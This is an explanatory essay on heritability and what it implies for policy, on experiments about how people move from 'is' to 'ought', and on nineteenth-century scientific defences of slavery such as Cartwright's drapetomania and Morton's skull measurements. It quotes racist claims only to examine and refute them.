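Low heritability does not mean that a trait is easy to change either. "Environmental" variance in this model covers everything except genes, including illness, chance meetings and errors in the test. A trait could have a heritability of 0.1 even if every government attempt to change it failed.

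### Goldberger's eyeglasses

In 1977 the psychologist Hans Eysenck, commenting on a twin study of earnings, suggested that if genes explained so much of people's earning capacity, the British Royal Commission on the Distribution of Income and Wealth might as well "pack up". The American economist Arthur Goldberger replied in 1979 that, by the same reasoning, a Royal Commission on the Distribution of Eyeglasses could pack up if genes explained most of the variation in eyesight, and a commission on umbrellas could pack up if rainfall had natural causes.

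The economist Charles Manski made the point more exact in a 2011 article, excerpted by DeLong (2018) in *Should-Read*. In his example, nobody in a population has glasses, and how well people see depends only on their genes. The heritability of good sight is then 1, the highest possible value. We cannot infer from this whether glasses would help, because the data come from a world without them. In Wilson's disease, a similar case from medicine, people inherit a defective enzyme and cannot get rid of the copper in their food, which eventually poisons them. Lewontin notes that the disease is 100 per cent heritable among people who eat normally and take no medicine, but that a drug which removes the copper prevents it completely.

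Goldberger's argument therefore refutes the inference from "highly heritable" to "no new measure could work". Manski was dismayed that Herrnstein and Murray still wrote of "the limits that heritability puts on the ability to manipulate intelligence" in *The Bell Curve*, fifteen years after Goldberger. But the argument doesn't show that a remedy exists. The joke works because we already know that glasses correct bad sight. Someone who hopes to raise school results still has to find and test an equivalent remedy.

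Heritability may still be useful to a government. Manski came close to denying this, but Collins replies in *The use of heritability in policy development* that the estimate can help in comparing other responses to poor sight, such as preventing it. If nearly all the existing variation in eyesight is genetic, then differences in how people now live have little effect on it, and a campaign for better reading lamps looks unpromising.

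The same reasoning applies to reforms that only spread existing conditions more evenly. In the test example, giving every child the same environment would remove at most the environmental variance of 40. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and roughly the typical distance from the average, would fall from 10 to about 7.7, a reduction of less than a quarter. With a heritability of 0.1, the same reform would reduce it by about two-thirds. A defender of the status quo who has given up the claim about new measures can still argue that equalizing existing conditions would have a limited effect when heritability is high, which is a much better claim.

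Using heritability to predict how much inequality would remain in equal environments assumes that genetic and environmental effects simply add up, and Lewontin denied that they generally do. He imagined his readers, some thin and some plump, all fully clothed and with the same body temperature. If they all went naked into the snow, the thin ones would cool faster, so a genetic difference in body fat would become a difference in temperature. The readers share the same environment in both cases, but the genetic difference affects their temperature only in the snow. Similarly, how much inequality would remain if everyone had the same schooling may depend on which schooling they all got.

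Genes can also affect people through the way others treat them. *Social-Science Genomics*, a review for economists by Benjamin, Cesarini and colleagues, takes an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks. A century ago, having two X chromosomes greatly reduced how much education a person got. In many countries the effect has since shrunk, and in some it has reversed, mainly because schools and employers removed barriers to women. The old effect was genetic by the standard definition because it began with a difference in chromosomes, but it worked through rules that people could repeal. Likewise, if the country that reserves well-paid jobs for brown-eyed people began to treat everyone equally, the resulting genetic variance in income would disappear.

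### Estonia before and after independence

If heritability depends on how people live, it should change when a country changes its institutions. Kaili Rimfeld and colleagues looked for such a change in *Genetic influence on social outcomes during and after the Soviet era* (2018). They analysed DNA from 12,500 Estonians and compared people who grew up under Soviet rule with those who grew up after independence in 1991. They measured genetic influence using polygenic scores, and also estimated heritability from whether unrelated people who are slightly more alike genetically have more similar outcomes.

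By both measures, DNA differences explained about twice as much of the variance in education and occupational status in the post-Soviet group. A Phys.org news report, *Study results suggest genetic influence on social outcomes* (2018), gives figures for education of about 2 per cent in the Soviet era and about 6 per cent afterwards. A later paper on Germany gives the post-Soviet figure as about 3.8 per cent, which is closer to double. Either way, the scores left well over 90 per cent of the variance unexplained.

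Rimfeld's team treats genetic influence as a measure of meritocracy. They reason that schools and employers who reward talent and hard work, rather than privilege, are rewarding partly genetic traits. This may be what happened in Estonia, but we can't tell from the figures alone, because heritability is also high in the country of the brown-eyed. The study also compared older people with younger ones in a single country, so any other difference between the generations could have contributed.

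Germany is a better comparison, because the western half kept its institutions while the eastern half replaced them. Fraemke, Willems and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Associations With Educational Attainment in East Versus West Germany*, studied 1,930 people. Among those who turned 15 before reunification in 1990, a polygenic score explained about 9 per cent of the variance in schooling in both East and West. Among younger people, it explained 11 per cent in the West and 35 per cent in the East. A score for height showed no such change, so genetic associations had not strengthened in general.

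The 35 per cent figure comes from only 107 people. The researchers give a range of 20 to 47 per cent and warn that small samples tend to exaggerate effects. The equal figures before 1990 also fit poorly with the idea that communism suppresses genetic influence, because the East should then have started lower. In *Genetic effects on educational attainment in Hungary*, Ujma, Eszlári and colleagues (2021) found a stronger association among Hungarians who reached higher education after communism and no such rise among English participants of the same ages, but with 829 Hungarians they could not rule out chance.

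Institutions also seem to affect heritability in countries that were never communist. Hannu Lehti of the University of Turku told PsyPost that twin data show smaller genetic effects, and larger effects of family background, in countries that sort children into different schools early. Germany does this at around age ten, while Finland and Norway wait until sixteen. Together, these studies make it fairly safe to say that the heritability of schooling varies with how a country runs its schools, but they are much weaker evidence about which way of running schools is fair.

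### Two handfuls of seed

The most bitter disputes about heritability have concerned differences between groups. In 1969 the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen published an article in the *Harvard Educational Review* called "How Much Can We Boost IQ and Scholastic Achievement?" He put the heritability of IQ at about 80 per cent and argued that programmes to raise poor children's scores had failed. He also thought it reasonable to suppose that genes partly explained the roughly 15-point gap between the average scores of Black and white Americans.

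Lewontin replied the following year with an example about maize. A grower takes two handfuls of seed from a sack that contains many genetic varieties and plants each handful in its own uniform bed. The first bed has a complete supply of nutrients, while the second has half the nitrates and lacks a trace of zinc. Within each bed all the plants have the same environment, so the differences in height among them are entirely genetic and the heritability is 1. The plants in the second bed are shorter on average, entirely because they received fewer nutrients.

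Lewontin also described the reverse case, in which each of two groups consists of genetically identical plants but the groups differ from each other. Heritability within each group is then zero, while the difference between them may be wholly genetic. High or low heritability within groups therefore doesn't show whether a difference between groups is genetic. In his 1982 lecture, Lewontin noted that differences in skin colour among white New Yorkers are largely genetic, but the difference between them and their richer relatives in Miami comes from the sun.

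Jensen accepted the logic but thought a purely environmental explanation of the 15-point gap was implausible. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15, and so a variance of 225. If heritability within each group is 0.8, the environmental variance is a fifth of that, or 45, and its standard deviation is about 6.7. To explain the whole gap, the two groups' environments would have to differ on average by 15 ÷ 6.7, or about 2.2 standard deviations. The average Black child's environment would have to be as bad for test scores as the worst 1 or 2 per cent of white children's environments. The gap could instead come from some factor that, like the missing zinc, affected everyone in one group and nobody in the other, but Jensen thought no one had identified such a factor.

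This is the best argument the hereditarians, as Jensen and his supporters came to be called, have had. It depends heavily on the heritability estimate, since a value of 0.5 lowers the required difference to 1.4 standard deviations. Its main weakness emerged in the 1980s, when the political scientist James Flynn collected old test results and found that average scores had risen steeply in many countries. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982, far too fast for genetic change. Jensen's arithmetic would have made an environmental change of that size look incredible too. Racial discrimination could also be the missing zinc, because it can affect every member of a group, rich or poor.

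Some of Jensen's evidence was bad too. According to The New York Review of Books, he relied on the English psychologist Cyril Burt's figures for separated twins, which critics later exposed as fraudulent. Lewontin predicted that research on the heritability of IQ might never recover from the scandal, but it did, and later twin studies that didn't use Burt's data also found substantial heritability.

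Lewontin knew of only four sets of observations that gave more direct evidence on the gap. In one, German women's children fathered by Black American soldiers scored slightly higher than those fathered by white soldiers. In another, Black children who entered British children's homes before six months of age scored slightly higher than white children in the same homes. Neither difference was statistically significant. The other two found that Black children with more European ancestry scored no higher than those with less. Lewontin thought this evidence pointed "unambiguously" to no genetic difference. That claims too much for a few small studies, especially since the army had screened the soldiers. Still, these are not the results one would expect if genes explained most of the gap.

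### Estimates for schooling and income

Current estimates of heritability depend heavily on the method. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. Researchers estimate heritability by doubling the difference between the correlations for the two kinds of twins. If the correlation in schooling is 0.8 for identical twins and 0.6 for fraternal twins, heritability is 0.4. The method attributes another 0.4 of the variation to the environment that twins share and the remaining 0.2 to everything else. These correlations are invented, but they match the result of a meta-analysis covering ten countries, cited in *Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment*. The meta-analysis attributed about 40 per cent of the variation in schooling to genes and about 40 per cent to shared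 environment.

Heritability estimates vary widely between studies. PsyPost's *Genetic factors drive the link between cognitive ability and socioeconomic status* describes a study that attributed 49 to 66 per cent of the differences in education at age 27 to genes. Arpawong and Prescott report published estimates from 23 to 80 per cent.

Critics of the method suspect that parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, which would make the heritability estimates too high. The tendency of educated people to marry each other biases the estimates downward, because it means fraternal twins share more than half of the genetic variants that matter for schooling. *Conventional twin studies overestimate the environmental differences between families* argues that the formula then counts some genetic similarity as an effect of the home.

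*The genetic and environmental composition of socioeconomic status in Norway* (Ebeltoft, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of estimating heritability, using samples from one group of more than 170,000 Norwegian parents. Incomes came from official registers and were averaged over ages 35 to 45. Comparing siblings and cousins gave a heritability of 30 per cent for income. Methods that use the DNA of unrelated people gave less than 7 per cent for income and, in one case, 20 per cent for education. The family method's estimates also depended on assumptions about cousins. Its estimate for wealth was 56 per cent if cousins shared no relevant environment, but 25 per cent when the researchers estimated from the data how much they shared.

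The methods' estimates differ partly because the DNA methods measure common variants, mostly places where people differ by a single letter of DNA, and miss the effects of many rare ones. Benjamin and colleagues show that heritability based on the measured variants alone can never exceed heritability based on the whole genome.

But DNA methods can also overestimate genetic influence. A variant may predict schooling because parents who carry it read more to their children, or because it is common in a region with good schools. Studies within families avoid most of this, because each child receives one of a parent's two variants at random. Ebeltoft and colleagues cite such studies, in which estimates shrank by 49 to 76 per cent for education and by 67 to 76 per cent for income. A similar reduction in Norway would leave estimates of roughly 5 to 10 per cent for education and about 2 per cent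 for income. For occupational status, *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay* found that predictions lost more than half their strength within families. It attributed the loss about equally to parents' influence and to similar people marrying each other.

These corrections widen the gap with the twin studies. *Missing Heritability*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that even an uncorrected figure of 17 per cent for schooling is far below the twin estimates, so lowering it hardly affects the puzzle. Rare variants may account for much of the difference, or the twin estimates may be too high, and probably both are partly true. The answer matters for estimating how much equalising existing schools would achieve, but not for deciding whether to try a new teaching method, because even the highest of these figures sets no limit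 on what the method could do.

### Polygenic scores across ancestry groups

Hereditarians now rely less on Jensen's arithmetic than on polygenic scores and ancient DNA, according to Anthropology.net's *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026). The essay rightly accepts that genes can tell populations apart, and warns hereditarians' opponents against denying it. Slight differences at thousands of places in the genome, taken together, reveal a good deal about where someone's ancestors lived, as the statistician A. W. F. Edwards showed in 2003. Many people have wrongly inferred the opposite from Lewontin's 1972 calculation that about 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within populations and only about 6 per cent between the groups then called races. The essay focuses on whether polygenic scores can support a comparison between groups.

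Polygenic scores predict much less well outside the population that supplied the data. In a national survey, the score for schooling that James Lee and colleagues published in 2018 explained about 11 per cent of the variance among white Americans but less than 2 per cent among African Americans. One reason is that the variants researchers measure are mostly markers. A marker predicts schooling because people who carry it also tend to carry a nearby variant that has an effect. These associations between variants differ from one population to another, so a marker that works well in Norway may be nearly useless in Nigeria. Variants also differ in how common they are, and some that matter in one population are too rare in another for researchers to detect.

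Even if researchers identified every causal variant, those variants might have different effects under different conditions. Of the roughly three million people in the largest genetic study of schooling, 98.6 per cent had completed their education in free-market democracies. Fraemke and colleagues restricted their German analysis to people of European ancestry partly because polygenic scores predict much less accurately across ancestry groups.

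Comparing the average scores of two groups is even riskier. When a study mistakenly attributes the effect of good local schools to a genetic variant, the error is tiny and may hardly affect a comparison between two neighbours. But a score adds up the effects of thousands of variants, and if the errors run in the same direction, they can produce a large difference between group averages even when the groups do not differ genetically in the trait. For example, an apparent genetic difference in height between northern and southern Europeans shrank greatly when geneticists used data less affected by these errors.

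The same caution applies to ancient DNA. In April 2026 Ali Akbari, David Reich and their team reported on 15,836 people who had lived in West Eurasia. They found that combinations of genetic variants that predict cognitive test performance today had become more common there over ten thousand years. When an early version appeared in 2024, the hereditarian writer Emil Kirkegaard concluded that "the hunter-gatherers were apparently much duller than the farmers." But researchers learned what those variants predict by studying living people, nearly all of whom had been to school. Nobody knows how the same variants affected people who never went to school. A trend within West Eurasia also doesn't show how its people compare with people elsewhere.

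Writing in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2025, three hereditarian authors complained of censorship and quoted the psychologist Eric Turkheimer as urging researchers to reanalyse twin studies by race. Turkheimer's *Scarr-Rowe is Not About Race* (2026) reproduces the whole passage, in which he says that such analyses had become possible and warns against accumulating them without a theory. Lewontin's second maize example shows that a genetic contribution to the gap in test scores is logically possible. But hereditarians need evidence that there is one, and neither high heritability within groups nor a difference in average polygenic scores provides it.

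## Experiments on how people move from "is" to "ought"

Someone may know that heritability doesn't measure how hard a trait is to change, and that no finding about genes can establish on its own that incomes are fair, yet still feel that such a finding somehow justifies the status quo. Psychologists have run experiments to find out why. The experiments can't show whether the inference is valid, but they can reveal the unstated assumptions people rely on when they make it, some of which are about facts rather than values.

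### Explaining roses by their beauty

Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Bias in Explanation Underlies “Is”-to-“Ought” Inferences*, trace the inference to the way people explain things. When people wonder why lovers give roses on Valentine's Day, they think first of facts about roses, such as their beauty and scent. Facts about history or trade come to mind less readily, although much of the answer is that businesses needed a flower they could import in bulk from warmer countries in February. Psychologists call this the inherence bias, a tendency to explain a pattern by features of the things involved. If roses seem the obvious flower, people struggle to imagine giving anything else and then move from "it has to be this way" to "it ought to be this way". Tworek and Cimpian think each step makes the next more likely but does not guarantee it.

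Tworek and Cimpian tested this in five studies with 629 adults and children. In the first, 122 American adults read six short texts in the style of press releases, one of which reported that 94 per cent of Americans eat pizza. Participants rated from 1 to 9 whether it was good, or as it should be, that so many people did these things. They also rated 15 explanations, such as that toothpaste contains mint because the tingle makes teeth feel clean. Participants who rated these explanations more highly also approved more of the common habits. The correlation was 0.30, so differences in one score accounted for about 9 per cent of the differences in the other. It remained after the researchers allowed for education, reasoning ability, political views and belief that the world is just.

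The same correlation could arise if some people tend to agree with every statement. Tworek and Cimpian therefore asked another 112 adults how much they approved of typical behaviours, such as giving roses on Valentine's Day, and atypical ones, such as giving sweaters. Those with a stronger preference for inherent explanations approved more of the typical behaviours but not of the atypical ones. The effect was small, about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation of preference. It was somewhat larger in a preregistered replication with 168 people, but the pattern did not appear in a further study in which the common behaviours were less dominant. Conservatism, which had predicted little in the pizza study, here predicted approval of typical behaviour more strongly than the preference for inherent explanations did.

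A third study found a correlation of 0.45 among 80 children aged four to seven. Tworek and Cimpian then tested whether explanations cause the approval. They gave about half of 267 adults a questionnaire full of forceful historical explanations, for example that paper and books are rectangular only by "historical happenstance". The others read similar statements without explanations. Everyone then answered the questions about pizza and the other habits. Average approval was 5.45 among those who read historical explanations and 5.78 among the others, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations.

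In the last study, 48 children heard either inherent or historical explanations of familiar facts. An inherent explanation was that brides wear white because white is really bright, and a historical one was that an important queen wore white and then everyone copied her. On a scale from 0 to 1, the children's belief that things were as they should be averaged 0.74 after inherent explanations and 0.66 after historical ones. They were also more willing to say that people could change a custom when it had a historical explanation, which fits the proposal that inherent explanations lead people to "ought" by making facts seem necessary.

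The children's study is the better test because, as Tworek and Cimpian acknowledge, the adults' questionnaire also makes people distrust whatever explanation first occurs to them. This general caution might have lowered the adults' ratings. The adults were not very inclined to infer "ought" in the first place, since a rating of 5.78 is less than a point above the middle of the scale.

Another difficulty is that many of the inherent explanations describe an advantage. If mint makes teeth feel clean, that is a reason to put it in toothpaste. Someone who concludes that toothpaste should contain mint is relying on a bridge premise that hardly anyone would dispute, and any mistake they make is about the history of toothpaste. It is less clear why people would think something is good because it seems necessary.

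### What a virdex ought to look like

Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo (2022), in *How “is” shapes “ought” for folk-biological concepts*, share the doubt about necessity and propose a different link between "is" and "ought". They think people explain common biological features by what the features are for, and then use that purpose as a standard. For example, if zebras have stripes for camouflage, a zebra without stripes is worse off.

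Four studies with 591 adults used invented animals so that participants would have no prior opinions about them. In the first, 97 people learned, for example, that most "virdexes" have very many spots, and then suggested why. Nearly half mentioned a function. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that virdexes ought to have many spots, and their beliefs about God and evolution made no difference. Those who mentioned a function did not agree more strongly than the rest, possibly because agreement was already so high.

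In the second study, half of the 197 participants read that the animals lived undisturbed in the wild. The others read that people had bred the animals in captivity and that the present mix of features was a temporary accident. The first group mentioned functions in 78 per cent of their explanations, and the second group in 11 per cent. As with the queen's white dress, people who learned that the pattern could easily have been otherwise were also less inclined to say that the animals ought to have the common feature.

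Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo also checked what their participants meant by "ought". Participants answered the "ought" question much as they answered a question about what would be best for a virdex. Their answers were much less similar when they were asked whether a virdex without the feature had done something wrong, which most denied. This use of "ought" is roughly what Philippa Foot meant by "needs" when she said that an oak needs deep roots. It differs from the "ought" in "the poor ought to be poor", which concerns what people owe one another.

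In the other two studies, the researchers told people what a feature was good for without saying how common it was. People again thought the animals ought to have it, though less strongly if it had become useful by chance in a new habitat. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo conclude that the reasoning may be sensible but start from false beliefs, such as the belief that evolution always brings improvement. If so, teaching biology better might weaken the inference, even without teaching logic.

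### Old chocolate and new rules

The psychologist Scott Eidelman and his colleagues argue that people often move from "is" to "ought" without needing an explanation, treating a thing's existence as a sign that it is good (existence bias) and its age as a further sign (longevity bias). *Longer is Better?* describes five experiments by Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall. People rated both a degree requirement and acupuncture more highly the longer they believed each had been in use.

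The acupuncture result might be reasonable because useless practices tend to die out, much as Hayek argued. The researchers therefore turned to cases where survival is poor evidence. People found a painting more pleasing, and a live oak more attractive, when they believed it was older. In the last experiment, everyone ate the same chocolate, but half believed the brand had been on sale for 3 years and half for 73. The second group rated it higher. Nobody gave the brand's age as a reason, and those who thought it was old put more weight on the taste than the other group did.

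Crandall, Eidelman and two colleagues reported in 2009 that Americans were more willing to support torture when they read that it was an established practice.

Later work showed that these biases are not universal. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reported two studies in which people who resist change preferred long-standing and widespread things, while people who accept change rated the same things lower for being long-standing or widespread. In earlier data, the Americans who favoured a long-standing practice were the more Republican ones. An average preference for old things therefore depends partly on who takes part. People probably notice how old something is and then judge its age by their attitude to change, rather than all treating age as a merit.

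The existence bias has also failed to appear where it was expected. Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024), in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, adapted a question about degree requirements from an early experiment on the bias. They told some of 137 students that the existing rule was 32 credit hours and others that it was 38. Overall, the students showed no preference for the existing rule. A preference for the status quo did appear among 111 students comparing city council candidates and 130 considering a billboard law.

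All three studies found that people demand more justification for change. The students judging degree rules rated the need for good reasons at 6.36 out of 9 for a new rule and 5.34 for an existing one. In the billboard study, students who saw evidence that favoured the existing law on balance rated the justification for keeping it at 6.23, while those who saw equally strong evidence for the alternative rated the justification for switching at 5.28. Across seven samples with 535 people, participants demanded more justification for change by 0.69 standard deviations, a much larger effect than any in the experiments on explanation.

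Some extra caution about change is reasonable, and the reversal test is one way to check whether a person has a good reason for it. But the result also helps explain why defenders of the status quo can so often leave their norms unstated, since audiences ask for fewer reasons from them than from reformers.

### A motive to defend the system

According to system justification theory, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, people defend existing arrangements because they want to believe in them. ISSEP's *Précis for A Theory of System Justification* lists this motive as the theory's first tenet and describes it as often unconscious. People find it unpleasant to think that they live under unjust institutions, especially if they depend on those institutions and can't leave.

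In 2009 Aaron Kay and colleagues reported four experiments in which they strengthened people's motive to justify the existing social system and then described the current state of affairs to them. These participants were more likely than others to think that the existing distribution of political power, public funding, or men and women in politics and business was as it should be. Kay's group called this "injunctification". The review *System justification* lists threats to the system, dependence on it and being unable to escape it among the conditions that bring out the tendency.

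The same motive can also favour equality. *Women and (dis)interest in government*, a thesis that builds on Kay's work, reports an experiment in which 64 female undergraduates read that there were either many or few women in federal politics. The researcher also strengthened some participants' motive to justify the system. Those among them who had read that there were many women expressed more egalitarian attitudes than the other participants. The result is tentative because each group was small, but it makes sense that people who want to approve of whatever exists would approve of equality if they believe they already have it.

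Some of the evidence for the theory has failed to replicate. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers a 2005 study in which Kay and others used a threat to the system to change how people judged victims. Kakimoto and colleagues repeated the procedure in Japan in two preregistered experiments, published in 2026, and found no such effects. This failure matters for other studies that threaten the system, which is a standard way to strengthen people's motive to justify it. However, a failure in Japan doesn't refute a finding from North America, and the 2009 experiments measured something else.

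System justification theory and the inherence account make different predictions about arrangements that nobody has a stake in. A wish to defend one's own society can't explain why people think virdexes ought to have spots, or the results of a 2015 study in which Larisa Hussak and Cimpian told adults and children about invented groups, some much better off than others. People who favoured inherent explanations thought the inequality fairer, and children who heard a historical explanation for it approved of it less. But the inherence account doesn't obviously explain why people approve more of their country's parliament after learning how hard it is to emigrate.

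A decisive experiment would describe the same pay gap as existing either in the reader's own country or in a distant one, and explain it either by the workers' traits or by an old law. If only the explanation affects people's judgments, the country should make no difference once everyone has accepted the same explanation. If the judgments come only from the motive to defend their own society, people who feel dependent on their country should defend its pay gap even after accepting that it came from an old law. *Disentangling Reasons and Rationalizations* (Mitchell and Tetlock, 2011) similarly uses hypothetical societies, which give people nothing of their own to rationalize.

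The motive to justify the system may also affect which explanations people prefer, so measuring those preferences would not be enough. Victoria Brescoll and colleagues reported in 2013 that people with a stronger motive of this kind were more likely to accept that differences between men and women are innate. The two processes may then work together, with people choosing an inherent explanation partly because it lets them think well of their society.

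Reformers sometimes use this research to dismiss their opponents, which is a mistake. A person may defend a fair tax because they need reassurance, but their motive doesn't make the tax less fair.

### Reading that a difference is biological

Both accounts give some reason to expect a biological explanation of a social difference to make the difference seem more acceptable, and several experiments support this. In 2004 Brescoll and Marianne LaFrance found that people who read a news report giving a biological explanation of a sex difference endorsed gender stereotypes more than people who read a social explanation. *Functional Explanations Link Gender Essentialism and Normativity* (Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo, 2024) also cites a 2009 study by Thomas Morton and colleagues in which biological explanations increased people's endorsement of gender inequality.

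Class has received less attention. In 2013 Michael Kraus and Dacher Keltner found that people of higher social rank were more likely to believe that class differences have a genetic basis. When they led people to accept this belief, support fell for helping offenders to reform and make amends. This result concerns attitudes to punishment, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people think class differences are fair.

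Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo examined the steps between "is" and "ought". They told 289 adults that 87 per cent of biological mothers have a chemical called virdexin in their blood, and that fathers and childless women do not. The chemical is imaginary. At each step they asked participants what they assumed, then randomly assigned them to learn different information. The table shows how strongly one assumption led to the next.

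| What participants had learned | What they then assumed | Share who assumed it |
|---|---|---|
| Virdexin is innate | It serves some function | 91 per cent |
| Virdexin comes from modern medicine | It serves some function | 14 per cent |
| Virdexin is innate and helped people survive in the past | It benefits mothers or infants today | 91 per cent |

The researchers told some people that virdexin was innate but had never had a function. At the end, 60 per cent of them still said that it had served one.

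Participants then considered whether to ban doctors from prescribing a safe anti-nausea drug to pregnant women, given that the drug lowers virdexin. They supported the ban more if they had learned that virdexin reduces pain after birth, for mothers or for infants. Whether virdexin was innate made no difference to their support for the ban. Innateness did affect how much they agreed with the vaguer statement that mothers "ought to have" virdexin, but information about benefits had a larger effect. So when deciding whether to restrict someone's choices, people relied on a premise about benefits that they could have defended openly. Innateness mattered mainly because, without other information, they took it as evidence of a benefit.

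The experiment had a preregistered plan and its results were mostly very clear, but it concerned a chemical in the blood rather than a social role. Nobody resents having virdexin, and a mother who has it gives up nothing. The claim that mothers ought to do most of the childcare places a burden on one group, and a benefit to infants would not settle whether mothers alone should bear it.

Biological explanations can also make people blame wrongdoers less. John Monterosso and colleagues found in 2005 that people excused bad behaviour more readily when they read that it came from something like a chemical imbalance rather than something like abusive parents. In 2012 Ismail and colleagues found that genetic explanations made people more accepting of male promiscuity. These results give some support to the worry that jurors will excuse a defendant if they hear that his impulse evolved. But people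 can blame a man less for giving in to an impulse without approving of what he did, and they may still want strict laws against acting on it.

Biological explanations of crime have not affected judges' sentences consistently. In 2012 Lisa Aspinwall and colleagues gave 181 American state judges an invented case of a violent psychopath. Judges who also read a biological explanation of his psychopathy sentenced him to an average of 12.8 years in prison, about a year less than the other judges did. When other researchers gave German judges a similar case, the biological evidence made them see the offender as less responsible but did not significantly shorten his sentence. It also made them more likely to commit him to a psychiatric hospital. Evidence of a cause in the brain can make an offender seem less guilty but also permanently dangerous.

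The experiments on gender and class provide weaker evidence than the virdexin study. Most were run before psychologists routinely registered their plans in advance, and small studies from that period have often failed to replicate. It is reasonable to believe that biological explanations sometimes make people more accepting of inequality, but the evidence is too weak to estimate by how much.

### From pizza to pay

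Pizza was a good topic for Tworek and Cimpian to ask about because few people have moral convictions about it, so existing convictions can't easily explain why approval went with a certain kind of explanation. But this also makes the results hard to apply to inequality. Someone who says it is good that so many Americans eat pizza may mean only that pizza is nice. People don't have to defend eating pizza to others who are worse off because of it, and they don't already have views about what pizza-eaters deserve.

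Hussak and Cimpian's study of invented rich and poor people is a closer match. So is *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality* (Blanchar and Eidelman, 2021), which reports that people who equate age with goodness also tend to explain social inequality by intrinsic causes and to think it legitimate. That study only measured existing attitudes, so the belief that inequality is legitimate might come first. But the same researchers had reported in 2013 that people who thought a social system was older also found its inequalities more legitimate, which suggests that the influence runs at least partly from perceived age to approval.

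In real disputes, these tendencies compete with many other influences. Changing adults' explanations moved their approval of everyday habits by a third of a point on a nine-point scale, and a person's income or party may easily outweigh that on tax. People may also overestimate how badly others will react to a biological finding. Explanations probably have the most effect on questions that a reader has never thought about. A study of genes is unlikely to change the mind of someone who has argued about inheritance tax for years, but a person who has never wondered why nurses earn less than engineers may take the first explanation offered as a reason to leave nurses' pay alone.

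## Nineteenth-century science in defence of slavery, women's exclusion and poverty

Participants in psychology experiments have little to gain from their answers, but nineteenth-century slaveholders, judges and taxpayers had a great deal to gain from believing that biology justified their position. Some respected physicians and scholars told them that it did. Some of these writers started from false claims, while others drew conclusions that didn't follow from roughly true ones.

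### Running away as a disease

In May 1851 a New Orleans medical journal published a report by the physician Samuel Cartwright, who chaired a committee that the Medical Association of Louisiana had set up to study the diseases of Black people. The Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005) describes the journal as reputable. In *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, Cartwright claimed that slaves who ran away often had a mental illness, which he called drapetomania, from the Greek for "runaway slave" and "mad". He wrote that planters could almost entirely prevent it by feeding and housing their slaves properly and never treating them as equals. If slaves became "sulky and dissatisfied" without cause, he favoured whipping them. He also described another disease, dysaesthesia aethiopica, whose sufferers broke tools and worked badly. He thought nearly all free Black people had it unless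 a white person directed them.

The descriptive claim was false, and Cartwright's own observations counted against it. He noticed that slaves tended to run away from masters who beat them or kept them short of necessities, and this treatment explains their running away without any disease. His diagnosis also contained a norm. The word "disease", like "healthy", both describes and evaluates, and running away can be a symptom only if obedience is the healthy state of a slave. Cartwright took that norm from the Bible. In his reading, God had declared Black people to be "the submissive knee-bender", and people ought to stay in the position God intended for them. Someone who believes this can defend slavery without the diagnosis, which would not persuade anyone who rejects the belief.

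Haller's *The Negro and the Southern Physician* describes a second argument of Cartwright's. Cartwright held that Black people left to themselves took in too little oxygen, which dulled their minds, and that forced labour cured this by sending "red, vital blood" to the brain. He concluded that slavery was good for them. This conclusion depends on the premise that it is permissible to force people to work for the sake of their own health, which Cartwright did not apply to white people with poor circulation. Slave owners had the most to gain from the theory, but Southern physicians could also gain, since Cartwright wanted Southern medical schools to teach the treatment of Black patients as a separate subject.

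According to Haller, most of the articles that answered Cartwright in Southern medical journals disagreed with him. One anonymous physician wrote in Charleston that Cartwright's anatomical differences came from imagination rather than dissection, and that white people had brought Africans to America for money. The journal's editor called this a "complete refutation" of Cartwright, but went on to defend slavery as morally and socially useful. Since he still defended slavery after giving up Cartwright's supposed facts, those facts can't have been what convinced him.

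In December 1854 a Northern medical editor ridiculed Cartwright's diagnosis. *Dr. Cartwright on "Drapetomania"* invents a similar disease among schoolboys, Effugium discipulorum, which makes them leave the classroom for the orchards, and says that teachers have treated it with whipping since the days of Solomon.

The federal census of 1840 wrongly recorded insanity among free Black people in the North at about ten times the rate among Black people in the South. In 1844 the secretary of state, John C. Calhoun, cited the figures to a British diplomat in defence of slavery. The Massachusetts physician Edward Jarvis had already checked the returns and found insane Black residents listed in Northern towns that had no Black residents. Showing that the figures were wrong was enough to answer Calhoun. But even if they had been right, he would still have needed a reason why people at risk of insanity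 should be enslaved.

### Morton's skulls

Samuel George Morton was a much more careful scientist than Cartwright. He was a Philadelphia physician who became president of the city's Academy of Natural Sciences. By 1849 he had acquired 867 human skulls, according to the Penn Museum. To measure brain size, he filled each skull with white pepper seed and then measured the seed's volume. He published his first averages in *Crania Americana* in 1839.

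The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had published a similar study three years earlier, using the weight of millet seed. Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, compares the two studies. Tiedemann never calculated averages, so Mitchell calculated the ones in this table from Tiedemann's data.

| Group, in the terms of the time | Morton's average (cubic inches) | Tiedemann's average (ounces) | Tiedemann's smallest and largest (ounces) |
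|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 87 | 39.6 | 27.8 to 57.5 |
| Mongolian | 83 | 38.4 | 25.0 to 49.2 |
| Malay | 81 | 38.6 | 19.4 to 49.2 |
| American (Native) | 80 | 39.2 | 31.8 to 59.0 |
| Ethiopian (African) | 78 | 37.2 | 25.0 to 54.3 |

Tiedemann's and Morton's averages both put Caucasians first and Africans last. But Tiedemann looked at how widely the ranges overlapped, and concluded that neither anatomy nor physiology could justify placing Africans below Europeans in mind or morals. He also praised Britain for abolishing slavery. Morton emphasized the differences between the averages, and neither man explained why his statistic was the right one.

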